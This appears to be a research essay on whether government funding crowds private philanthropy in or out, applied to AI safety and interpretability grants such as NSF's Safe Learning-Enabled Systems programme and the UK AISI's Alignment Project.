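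Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith examined more than 5,000 applications for large grants from Britain's National Lottery between 2002 and 2005. Reviewers scored each application, and a panel then chose the winners, sometimes passing over a charity in favour of one with a similar or slightly lower score. The economists compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed after the decision, without using instrumental variables. Because both groups had applied for the same kind of money, a general rise in need would probably affect them alike.

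According to Andreoni, winning a grant did not completely displace a charity's other income, and the data suggested that it attracted more. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1m a year and lasted well beyond the year of the award. Applicants usually wanted money for a distinct new activity, which would give other funders something new to support. A public grant that pays for an interpretability team's existing work might not attract other funding in this way.

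### Why experiments and donation records disagree

In their 2017 meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations*, De Wit and Bekkers found that about two thirds of earlier estimates showed crowding out and one third crowding in. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support was associated with an average fall of 64 cents in donations, compared with an average rise of 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory.

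Shared need could explain part of this 70-cent gap. An experimenter decides who faces the tax, so a hurricane cannot affect the comparison, but many studies of real donations lack this protection. The 6-cent average is close to the 2.5-cent rise that Andreoni and Payne found before they used their instrument, and it may be too high for the same reason. However, the lottery study has a strong design and still found no sign of large displacement.

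Another part of the gap comes from what donors know. Laboratory subjects can see exactly how much the charity has, but de Wit (2019) cites research showing that most real donors do not know how much government gives to the organisations they support. Public money was easier to notice when American states used lottery revenue to fund education. IZA's review reports that private contributions to education fell by 8%, partly because some states advertised the lottery money more heavily.

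De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show crowding out than studies of direct government spending, and that central government support was associated with higher donations. Grants from DARPA or the UK AI Security Institute are central government subsidies, so these findings are mildly encouraging. But they compare studies that used different methods, and do not show that choosing a subsidy over direct spending would change how a donor behaves.

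More recent reviews have not settled the question. IZA's updated review concludes that crowding out exists but is far from complete, and that studies using natural experiments find either small displacement or some crowding in. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compare explanations based on economics, politics, signals of quality and the behaviour of organisations, and find that none explains why results vary so widely. On a related question, a recent meta-analysis by Clochard, Imai and colleagues finds that people respond differently to matched gifts and to rebates, and that this difference is smaller outside the laboratory but does not vanish. If the same is true of crowding out, laboratory experiments may get its direction right but exaggerate its size.

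Almost all this research measures donations to particular charities, so it cannot show whether donors moved their gifts elsewhere. In *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations*, De Wit (2017) compared giving across fields in 19 countries and found that higher public spending on health and social protection was associated with more giving to the environment, international aid and the arts. Donors shifting their gifts between causes could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between countries, and the comparison does not show individual donors changing causes.

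### Large grantmakers and small donors

Most of these charities raise money from the public through letters, events and personal appeals, but an interpretability group may depend on two or three foundations whose staff read its research plans. Several of the causes of crowding out and crowding in work differently for such a group.

Professional grantmakers are much better informed than ordinary donors, because they read programme announcements and can ask applicants what other money they have. Donors in the tax records may have reacted weakly partly because they did not know about the public grants. A foundation would know, so it could respond more strongly, either by withdrawing from work that government now covers or by paying for what the public grant leaves out.

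Such foundations also learn less from an agency's choice of grantee, so Heutel's results for young charities apply best to new donors and new research groups.

Reduced fundraising carries over more easily to research groups, where the director can stop writing proposals instead of cancelling fundraising events. If the director spends $10,000 worth of time on an application with a one in five chance of winning $500,000, the expected return is $100,000, or $10 for every dollar of effort. A director who has just won a public grant may still skip the application, because the team's salaries are covered and suitable new researchers are hard to find. The group then loses a possible private grant even though no donor has turned it down.

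How much the field loses depends on what the foundation does with the money it saves. Suppose an interpretability laboratory planned to ask a foundation for $1.5m, then wins $1m from the government and asks for only $500,000. If the foundation would have funded the full request, the laboratory's accounts show complete crowding out. But the foundation still has the other $1m, and if it gives that to another interpretability team, the field gains the full value of the public grant. It may instead spend the money on model testing or leave it in the endowment if it can't find another good team.

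Andreoni and Payne recognise a similar possibility among ordinary charities. Some fundraising only moves gifts from one charity to another, so a charity that raises less can leave more for others. This is more likely with a foundation that has already set aside a budget for AI safety than with a household that gives only when someone asks. The 76-cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how much philanthropic funding AI safety as a whole would lose.

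Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a public grant with new private donations, which should be feasible if charities have simply stopped asking donors for money. Even without such a rule, a foundation can approach teams that have won public grants and ask what those grants do not cover, such as computing or a line of research outside the agency's interests. Staying in contact would also reduce the risk to a team if its public grant is not renewed, because a group that has stopped applying to foundations may have no other funder ready.

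## Whether public research grants attract private ones

Evidence from research funding is more relevant to interpretability than evidence from the accounts of arts groups and food banks. Private research funding usually rises along with public funding, but most of the private money comes from companies, and the effect on nonprofit funders looks much smaller.

### National totals and company records

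Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding “Crowd In” Private Funding of Science?*, asked whether private money would fill the gap if the US government cut its science budget. David, Hall and Toole (1999) summarise an earlier version of the analysis, which compared yearly changes in federal and private spending on basic research, using 41 years of national totals from 1953. When federal spending rose by 1%, private spending rose by about 1.04%. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, report Diamond's result as 62 cents more from industry for each federal dollar. Diamond called the finding preliminary, but if it held up, private funders could not be expected to replace lost federal money.

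Diamond controlled for the size of the economy but, as David and colleagues point out, did not use an instrumental variable, so an economic boom could have raised both public and private research spending.

Studies of companies are less encouraging. David and colleagues describe work by Frank Lichtenberg, who found that companies with more federal research contracts usually spent more of their own money on research too. But the relationship turned negative when he followed the same companies over time. The first result had appeared because companies that already did a lot of research were winning more contracts. Scott Wallsten studied 81 publicly traded companies eligible for a federal small-business grant program and concluded that the grants replaced the winners' own research spending almost dollar for dollar.

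### University departments

Lanahan and colleagues address the question about donors more directly, because they separate nonprofit funders from companies. They used an NSF survey in which universities report what they spent on research and who paid. Their sample covers 3,460 university fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014. They looked at changes within each department, which removes lasting differences between strong and weak ones, and used earlier years' funding as instruments. A 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 0.41% rise in nonprofit funding and a 0.47% rise in company funding.

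The effect on nonprofit funding is smaller in dollars than the percentages suggest. The federal government paid for 63% of university research and nonprofits for only 5% to 6%, so a 0.41% rise in nonprofit funding for each 1% rise in federal funding is 3 or 4 cents per extra federal dollar.

Even that small figure is uncertain. The estimates failed a test of whether the instruments were valid, although the test is unreliable with as many instruments as Lanahan and colleagues used. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Another concern is that nonprofits gave nothing in 30% of the yearly records, which Lanahan and colleagues entered as $1 because their method uses logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a department whose nonprofit funding goes from nothing to $50,000 then shows a change more than four times as large as one whose funding goes from $1m to $10m.

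The sample also excludes every department that lacked federal money in even one of the five years, so nothing in it resembles an interpretability group with its first public grant.

Federal funding showed no reliable effect on any private funder in mathematics and computer science as a whole. But in departments in the top quarter of their field for research spending, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit funding and a 1.21% rise in company funding, the largest responses in any discipline. Donors may have seen federal grants as a sign that these departments were worth supporting. Or government, nonprofits and companies may all have given these departments more because interest in machine learning was growing fast in those years.

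Donations to whole universities follow a similar pattern. Each extra dollar of federal research money raised private donations by about 65 cents at American research universities, but lowered them by 9 cents at universities that taught only up to master's level and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. These estimates come from tracking the same institutions over time and were checked with instrumental variables meant to affect federal funding but not donations. Donors may again see federal grants as a signal of quality, but many are paying for something other than research. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) reports that only 30% to 40% of the money donated to universities is specifically for research, so the 65 cents probably includes gifts for scholarships and buildings.

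### British medical research

*Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* (Sussex, Feng and colleagues, 2016) covers British research spending on ten groups of diseases from 1982. It counts government and charity spending together as "public" and drug companies' research spending as "private". Its model tests for a stable long-run relationship between the two and estimates how quickly each returns to it after a change. A 1% rise in public spending was associated with an eventual 0.81% rise in private spending, or between 83p and £1.07 for each extra pound of public spending. About 44% of the response came within a year, and the rest took decades.

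The effect may run in both directions, since changes in company spending also helped to predict later public spending. Sussex and colleagues had no figures for how drug companies divided their budgets between diseases, so they estimated the split from the companies' scientific publications.

This calculation counts charity funding as public, so it is better evidence of how a donor's grants affect company research than of how donors respond to government funding. When charity funding was considered separately, each extra pound was associated with an additional 72p to 94p from drug companies.

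The model also roughly estimates how charities react to government spending. When government spending grew by an extra 1%, charity spending the next year was 0.04% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.1% to a rise of about 1%, so the result is compatible with both heavy displacement and strong attraction. *Government and charity funding of cancer research*, another British study, also reports that there is little evidence on how the two affect each other.

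| Public money | Private response | Change per extra public dollar or pound |
|---|---|---|
| US federal spending on basic research | Company spending on basic research | +62 cents |
| Federal research money at US research universities | All donations to those universities | +65 cents |
| Federal research money at US liberal arts colleges | All donations to those colleges | −45 cents |
| Federal research money in US university departments | Nonprofit research funding | +3 to 4 cents |
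| UK government and charity medical research | Drug company research in the UK | +83p to £1.07 |

Only the fourth row measures what nonprofit funders spend on research, and it has the smallest effect.

### Who receives the extra money

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data and found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientific staff, particularly physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was often related to defence. Postrel's column about the findings, *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise. A general increase in engineers' pay is therefore a less likely explanation for the result.

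Pay accounts for about three quarters of research spending, according to a chapter published by NBER, an American economic research organisation. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what public research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. At those rates, a programme estimated to add 30 years of researchers' work would actually add between 20 and 23.

Higher pay can look like crowding in, so David and colleagues expect national comparisons such as Diamond's to exaggerate the amount of private research that public money attracts. Comparisons between departments or companies avoid most of this problem because one grant is too small to change pay across a profession.

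Companies probably influence the pay of experienced interpretability researchers more than government does. A public programme that offers university salaries is unlikely to hire many people away from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It could more easily hire from the nonprofits that donors support, even if it were too small to affect what companies pay.

### What donors fund alongside government

Shekhtman and colleagues used American tax forms to map 926,124 grants, worth $208bn, connected with science and higher education between 2010 and 2019. Donors gave 49% of the money within their own state, compared with the 4.5% expected if they had spread it across the country. Even 27 large foundations with a stated mission to advance research gave an average of 30% in their own state.

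The funding relationships also tended to last. Of those active in any one year, 69% continued the next year, and once a relationship had lasted seven years, the chance of another year was almost 90%. The typical amount barely changed over that time. Donors this steady would be slow to withdraw or add money when a public grant arrived, which fits the small effect that Lanahan and colleagues found.

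Scientists can have a different impression. In Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), the physicist Mark Raizen complains that foundations stop funding work once it has succeeded, because it is no longer high-risk, while federal agencies renew grants for good work. Both accounts can be right because tax forms name the university that received a grant but not the research team. A foundation can support the same university for ten years while moving from one laboratory to another, so a team could lose its funding even if the donor keeps giving to its university.

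The tax data also leave out grants to individuals and to organisations outside the United States, both of which matter in AI safety. Donors also tend to support the same recipients, and two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely as a random pair to share another. So when several foundations support a team that has won a public grant, it is hard to tell whether they followed the agency or one another.

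Foundations often say their role is to fund the earliest work. Conn (2025) writes that small, quick grants let scientists explore ideas long before those ideas are ready for competitive review. If donors fund early work and government funds later work, the two should rarely displace each other.

The history of CRISPR, a gene-editing technology adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses, does not fit this division. In *Funding CRISPR*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues (2022) analysed thousands of papers that acknowledged support from four large US agencies or four large foundations. Together, the agencies funded both the basic biology and the development of the technology. Three of the foundations concentrated on the technology. The fourth, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, had a funding pattern similar to that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency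 for medical research. In influential work from Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Broad Institute, several smaller foundations funded the same line of technical development as NIH.

So donors added money where government was already paying, but acknowledgements do not show whether the public grants attracted those donors or how much each funder gave. They also leave out most of what Conn describes, because a small grant for an idea that failed rarely leads to a cited paper.

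Interpretability has developed in a different order, with companies and donors paying for much of its basic science. A government that starts funding it later could support either more basic science or the practical tools its own agencies need. The CRISPR pattern gives little reason to assume that donors will naturally specialise in whatever government does not fund.

### When federal money became uncertain

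The upheaval in American science funding in 2025 and 2026 tests how foundations respond to a loss of public money. They should give less if public grants attract foundation grants, and more if public grants displace them. Congress rejected most of the Trump administration's proposed cuts, but *The Trump administration is finding new ways to withhold federal funding* (Riddle, 2026) reports that science advocates say the administration has since held money back in other ways.

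Several foundations gave more, or moved money towards researchers at risk. The Simons Foundation offered $45m to hire 55 junior academics in New York state and added $33.7m to two other programmes. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation set aside $55m for about 400 early-career researchers. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, which gives away about $11m a year, gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose grants had stopped or been late. Physics Today also reports that nearly 80% of respondents to a survey by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, which advises donors, were changing their grantmaking or considering it.

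The table sets these sums beside two measures of the loss.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $30.5bn | Cuts proposed for 2026 at four science agencies |
| Over $500m | University researchers' losses from disrupted NIH grants |
| $78.7m | Simons Foundation's new posts and increases |
| $55m | Moore Foundation's support for early-career researchers |
| $0.8m | Research Corporation's emergency grants |

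The $30.5bn comes from an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by the Alliance's president, France Córdova, who compares it with the $16.7bn that philanthropy gave to science in 2022. Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants, estimated the $500m, and the Wall Street Journal (2026) reported the estimate in August.

Together the three foundations supplied $134.5m, equal to 0.4% of the proposed cuts and 27% of the estimated NIH losses. Neither percentage is a rate of crowding out, because Congress never made most of the proposed cuts and much of the foundations' money went to physics, mathematics and other subjects outside medicine. The total also omits other donors, such as the W. M. Keck Foundation, which made two-year grants to 75 pairs of academics and doctoral students in California.

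It is also unclear how much of the money was new. The Moore Foundation's $55m was part of the roughly $210m it spent on science in 2025, and may have partly replaced other grants. The Keck Foundation, by contrast, says its initiative raised its yearly spending on basic research grants by more than half. Fear may have limited what other foundations did openly. The Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY reported that some foundations were joining forces to cover part of the shortfall amid worries about reprisals.

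The size of the public loss is just as hard to measure. NIH told the Wall Street Journal that it provided $27.17bn in the year to September 2025, more than the year before. If that is correct, foundations were responding to interrupted grants and general anxiety at least as much as to a fall in total funding.

Still, the foundations that responded moved in the opposite direction from government, while companies have moved in the same direction. David and colleagues describe interviews about energy research with research executives at 25 firms. An extra federal dollar led the firms to spend 6 cents more of their own money over two years, while a lost federal dollar led them to spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third. Companies had been building on federal work, so they did less when it shrank, whereas foundations were trying to keep researchers in science.

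The foundations' behaviour is also compatible with the positive relationship that Lanahan and colleagues found. A strong department wins grants from both public and private funders in an ordinary year, but in an emergency foundations can see who has lost money and may choose recipients for that reason.

Probably little of this rescue money went to AI. Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation told Physics Today that scientists outside the administration's priorities, which include AI, should be ready to change direction if they want federal money. A foundation that supports many sciences therefore has a reason to leave AI to government and redeploy its money to the fields that government is neglecting, but a donor that exists to reduce the risks of AI does not.

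### A small field with rich companies

Federal agencies paid for about half of research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, and philanthropy paid for 21%, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, says foundations can "fill gaps, not gulfs". The balance is very different in AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone was expected to give $1bn in 2026, while the Alignment Project is a fund of just over £27m. A donor as large as Coefficient Giving could replace a cancelled public programme of that size, or withdraw as much money as the programme brought in, without much strain on its budget. The small responses in American science as a whole are therefore a poor guide to how much a large AI safety donor might change its giving.

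The findings for strong computer science departments apply better to interpretability research, at least in university groups that already have federal grants. They are weaker evidence about independent nonprofits, which may be applying for public money for the first time.

The British drug companies are a less reliable comparison. A drug company can develop a published discovery into a product and sell it. An AI company can also adopt a published interpretability method, but outsiders will usually have tested it on open models, so the company's staff must test whether it works on their newest system. Public research could therefore lead the company to spend more, but it could also let the company drop work it would otherwise have done. David and colleagues cite a study of American semiconductor firms that cut their own research after joining a government-supported consortium, probably because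 they no longer needed to duplicate one another's work.

Corporate funding can also give government a reason to cut its own. When the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214m to $123m in 2004, it cited higher corporate funding. Such cuts appear to push university researchers towards private funders, with results that are less open and more often controlled by the companies that paid for them. In interpretability, those companies could be the developers whose models need independent verification. A donor who funds university research that Anthropic or Google could easily afford may still add something, because the researchers can publish freely and do not depend on the company whose claims they are checking.

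## Two programmes that pooled public and philanthropic money

At least two AI safety programmes have funded research with both public and philanthropic money. In the United States, NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set up the Alignment Project with other governments, companies, investors and donors. Neither is strong evidence that public money makes donors give more. The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards seem to include no interpretability research, and AISI lists the Alignment Project's backers without saying how much each gave.

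### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF announced its programme in February 2023 to fund research on keeping systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars, safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. The agency planned to spend $20m on about 18 awards, divided evenly between two financial years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5m over four years for larger projects that included experiments on a working system. Only American universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply. The deadlines were 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024.

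Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. NSF did not say how much of the programme's $20m was its own. If the $20m included this grant and the donors gave nothing else, they paid for a quarter of the programme.

NSF ran the expert review and decided which proposals to fund. The two donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, had no vote, but they could observe the review, read the proposals and see the reviewers' comments without the reviewers' names. NSF also shared information with them from the grantees' yearly reports. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

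NSF also barred applicants from volunteering to cover part of a project's cost, so a university could not improve its chances by bringing a foundation's money. Any crowding in therefore had to happen when NSF and the donors agreed on the programme, rather than in individual projects.

NSF later announced $10.9m for 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned for the first year. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, described two of them as among the programme's first grants. The $10.9m therefore covered proposals from the May 2023 deadline, not the whole programme. If NSF kept to its plan, about $9.1m was left for proposals submitted by January 2024.

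FindGrants, a website that copies grant listings, has a later entry that is probably the same research as one of the first 11 projects under a new award number, as can happen when a scientist changes universities. The entry's description closely matches that of the earlier project, on assessing the safety of autonomous systems. The newer award runs until July 2027, and NSF appears to have issued it in 2026, judging by its number.

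NSF now lists its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme as archived. NSF had promised only two deadlines, so archiving the programme broke no commitment, and some of the projects are still running. But the partnership did not become a lasting source of public money for AI safety.

### What the first 11 awards paid for

NSF published a short summary of each project. The table groups them by main topic.

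| Main topic | Awards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other systems in unfamiliar surroundings | 5 | Stress tests for self-driving software, University of Virginia |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Methods with safety guarantees, University of Pennsylvania |
| Generative AI | 2 | Mathematical assurances about systems like ChatGPT, Harvard |
| Electric power systems | 1 | Reliability in rare events, Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
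| Detecting unusual data | 1 | Algorithms that recognise unfamiliar inputs, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Interpretability | 0 | |

Some projects could be classified differently. The second Pennsylvania project, for example, could go under learning methods instead of systems in unfamiliar surroundings. The count of zero interpretability projects is more certain, because no summary mentions studying a model's internal computations. A project with a two-sentence summary could still include some interpretability work, but that was not the main purpose of any project.

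NSF had asked for such work in its call, which listed "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" as something that safety might sometimes require. However, every applicant also had to define safety for a whole system, state the conditions in which it would hold, and explain how to prove or test it. An engineer designing a monitor for a robot can do all of this, but a researcher studying how a language model stores concepts would struggle, because the work may be years away from any guarantee about a whole system.

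Interpretability researchers may have read the rules and not applied, or they may have applied and been rejected. If they did not apply, a donor could negotiate a broader call next time. If they applied and reviewers preferred robotics, a broader call would not help much, and the donor would do better to fund interpretability directly. Open Philanthropy could see the proposals, so it should know which happened.

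### What the donors' $5m added

How much the donors' grant added depends on what NSF would have done without it. This table assumes that the donors gave $5m, that NSF spent the full $20m, including their gift, and that the donors would otherwise have given the $5m to other AI safety work. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| NSF's spending on the programme without the donors | Added to the programme by the donors' $5m | Net change in AI safety spending |
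|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +15 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | −5 |

In the first row, the donors persuaded NSF to fund a subject it would otherwise have ignored, and each philanthropic dollar brought in three public dollars. In the second, the donors only moved $5m from their own grants to a programme whose awards they could not choose. In the last, NSF used the donors' money in place of its own, and AI safety lost $5m.

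Three facts support the first row. NSF presented the programme as a partnership from the first day, named both donors in its opening description, and did not continue the programme alone. But nine of the 11 projects concern robots, power systems, learning methods and unusual data, which are established subjects in engineering and computer science, so many of these researchers could probably have applied to NSF's ordinary programmes. If so, some of the $15m in public money was not new to them.

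Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety well before 2023, and here it gave money to a government agency. If the grant changed anybody's behaviour, it is more likely that philanthropy attracted public money, which is the reverse of crowding in.

The correspondence between NSF and Open Philanthropy before February 2023, and any NSF budget plan from before the agreement, would settle most of this. A plan that already included $15m would support the second row. It would also help to know what happened to the applicants NSF rejected. If most of them soon found other federal money for the same projects, the programme added less research than it funded.

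### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, offering up to £1m per project to researchers in fields from computer science to economics. The fund started with over £15m, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The government invited other donors, companies and governments to join.

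The £15m was a lot of money for the field. It is about $20m at the exchange rate OpenAI used when it joined. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at about $12m. Transformer is a news publication that gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 researchers, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, applied by the deadline of 10 September 2025. AISI's staff judged each idea on its relevance, feasibility, originality and likely use, and on the team behind it. They shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, which was at most 7.5% of all applicants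 and 59% of those shortlisted.

AISI announced the winners in February 2026, along with £12m of new funding, which took the total to £27m. Six partners had joined: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects were in eight countries.

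### Who paid the £27m

Some partners announced their own contributions, but AISI's list of backers has no amounts. The table shows what is known.

| Backers | Kind of funder | Amount | Share of £27m |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company | £5.6m | 21% |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | Up to £5m in computing credits | Up to 19%, if the total includes credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Public | C$1m, roughly £0.5m | 2% |
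| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Australia's AI Safety Institute | Public | Not stated | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | Companies | Not stated | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropy | Not stated | Unknown |
| Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | Investors | Not stated | Unknown |

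Between £16m and £21m of the fund therefore came from partners whose shares are unknown, including the British government and every philanthropic donor. Renaissance Philanthropy may have given little or none of its own money, since its known role is to help administer OpenAI's grant.

The fund grew by £12m after a first £15m, but this does not show that each public pound crowded in 80p. Private partners had already paid for part of the first £15m. OpenAI supplied £5.6m of the later £12m, so at most £6.4m was philanthropic, and some of that presumably came from Microsoft, Sympatico Ventures and Australia, whose contribution was public money. Even an exact figure would not show what the donors would have done with the money if the fund had not existed.

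### How much of it went to interpretability

AISI invited proposals on interpretability, which My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists alongside about ten other areas, from cryptography to cognitive science. The Alignment Project's description of interpretability emphasises finding hidden properties of a model, such as deception, and changing the model's behaviour by intervening in its internal workings. If £27m were divided equally among 11 areas, interpretability would receive about £2.5m, enough for five or six average projects.

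AISI's announcement of the awards has no count by area. Public descriptions of eight of the projects give some idea of the range:

- AISI described three. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system whose parts exchange messages in ordinary language, so that people can inspect its reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.
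- The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, will employ five people full-time for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.
- Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, described four Canadian projects. Their subjects are game theory, corrective training, rare failures, and simulated physics data for testing what models learn.

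None of the eight is plainly an interpretability project, but three come close. The German team could look for signs of test awareness in models' activations, as Anthropic has. The Canadian physics project will train models on data whose underlying causes are known, then check whether the models have learned those causes, which may involve looking inside them. LawZero's aim is similar to that of interpretability research, but it is designing a new system to be readable, whereas most interpretability researchers study existing systems.

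Eight projects out of 60 are too few to estimate the share, especially since AISI chose three of them to show variety. A reliable count would need a description of every project and one definition of interpretability. The count could be much higher if the definition included any project that uses a model's internals than if interpretability had to be the main purpose.

If one eleventh of a shared fund goes to interpretability, a £1m gift pays for about £91,000 of interpretability research, compared with £1m if the donor makes the grants itself. For a donor who cares only about interpretability, the fund does better only if the gift also brings in more than £10m that other funders would not have spent on alignment. A donor who thinks all eleven areas are equally useful loses nothing by giving to the fund.

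### Whether the partners' money was additional

OpenAI's contribution is the best documented. OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant of $7.5m (about £5.6m) would not create a new programme or influence the selection. It would only let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already assessed.

The fund's £27m for 60 projects averages £450,000 each, so OpenAI's £5.6m would pay for about 12 projects. If the £27m includes Amazon's £5m in computing credits, the average cash grant is about £370,000 and OpenAI's money would pay for about 15. The fund could therefore support 12 to 15 more projects than it otherwise could have, if AISI would not have found the money elsewhere.

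The field might have had them without the British fund. OpenAI wanted to support research outside the big companies and might have given the same $7.5m to a university or a nonprofit. Some of the researchers might have found another funder. Even if the fund did attract OpenAI's money, OpenAI is a company, so this is weak evidence about philanthropy.

OpenAI's stated reasons for joining included AISI's existing process for making grants and its large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. Screening 800 applications is expensive, and the cost hardly changes if the fund then makes 60 grants instead of 48. Once AISI had done this work, a partner could put nearly all of its money into research. The public spending could therefore have crowded in some funding, mainly from donors that do not run their own competitions.

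Canada's contribution looks less additional. The Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1m for the British fund through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The money supports four projects in Canada, each with C$165,000 for one year and possibly a second. They are now among 16 projects in a research programme that CIFAR already ran for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Canada could have paid the same scientists without the partnership. Working with Britain may have changed which topics they proposed, or brought them computing and advice, but the money seems to have gone roughly where Canadian public money would have gone anyway.

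The same may be true of some philanthropic partners. A foundation with a fixed AI safety budget could join the coalition, pay for projects it already liked and cut its other grants by the same amount. The fund would then grow without increasing total funding for AI safety. A foundation could also raise its budget because it trusts AISI's reviewers to find good projects. The list of backers would look the same in either case.

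The 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win could help measure additionality. They had passed the first assessment, so they are the best available comparison with the 60 winners. Suppose that ten of the 41 went ahead within two years with similar money from elsewhere. At the same rate, about 15 of the 60 winners would have gone ahead without the fund, so it would have added about 45 projects. The winners were probably stronger and would have found other money more easily, so 45 would be somewhat too high. Comparing only proposals with scores close to the cut-off would reduce this problem.

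To find out whether philanthropy grew, we would need AISI to publish each partner's contribution, with cash and credits listed separately, and the date it was promised. We would also need the foundations' budgets, to see whether the money came from an existing AI safety programme. The most useful document would be a foundation's own note, written before it joined, about what it would fund if it stayed out.

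The fund pays in arrears, which could also hide some cooperation with donors. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, grantees do the work first and receive the money afterwards. A university can usually manage this, but a small nonprofit may need money from elsewhere to pay its staff in the meantime. A donor that provides this money makes the public grant usable, but might seem to be duplicating it.

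### The missing second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the British government expected a second round to open that summer. In March AISI was still telling researchers to expect it in *Our priority research areas*. By August AISI had changed the notice in *The Alignment Project* to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other grants to academics.

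AISI gave no reason in the notice. The fund may have had no money left. In February the government described the £27m as available for alignment research, but by August AISI reported awarding more than that in the first round. If so, a second round would have needed new contributions from the government or its partners. AISI may also have wanted its staff to supervise its 60 existing projects, or may have changed its priorities. Nothing it has published confirms any of these explanations.

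A general retreat from AI safety is unlikely. On 24 October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120m, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The pledge came after the change of plan, so it is not evidence of what AISI could afford in the summer, and the government did not earmark the money for outside alignment researchers. That month AISI still had an Alignment team and was recruiting someone to lead its work on risks from AI agents.

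The first-round winners keep their grants. The risk that the programme would not be renewed fell on people who had planned to apply in the summer, and on any of the 41 unsuccessful finalists who hoped to try again. It also fell on the coalition, because a donor who joined because AISI screened proposals well has lost that service for now and must find projects some other way.

### From government to Resolution

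Several people from the team that ran the fund also left AISI in 2026. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit first called Sequent, with co-founders from the donor-funded research group Timaeus. More of AISI's alignment researchers were to follow. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

There is no evidence that the departures and the missing round, which came within months of each other, were causally linked. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he had mixed feelings about it. He called AISI his favourite job so far, encouraged others to apply for his post, and planned to continue as an adviser. He explained only his own decision and did not mention the second round.

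In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of $160m from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grant includes $108m that is firm and $52m that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The founders had hoped to raise between $100m and $150m at first. Coefficient Giving is their only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

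At the same exchange rate, the whole Alignment Project was worth about $36m. One donor's firm commitment to one organisation is three times that amount, and the full grant would be more than four times. Coefficient Giving could have afforded to fund a second round by itself.

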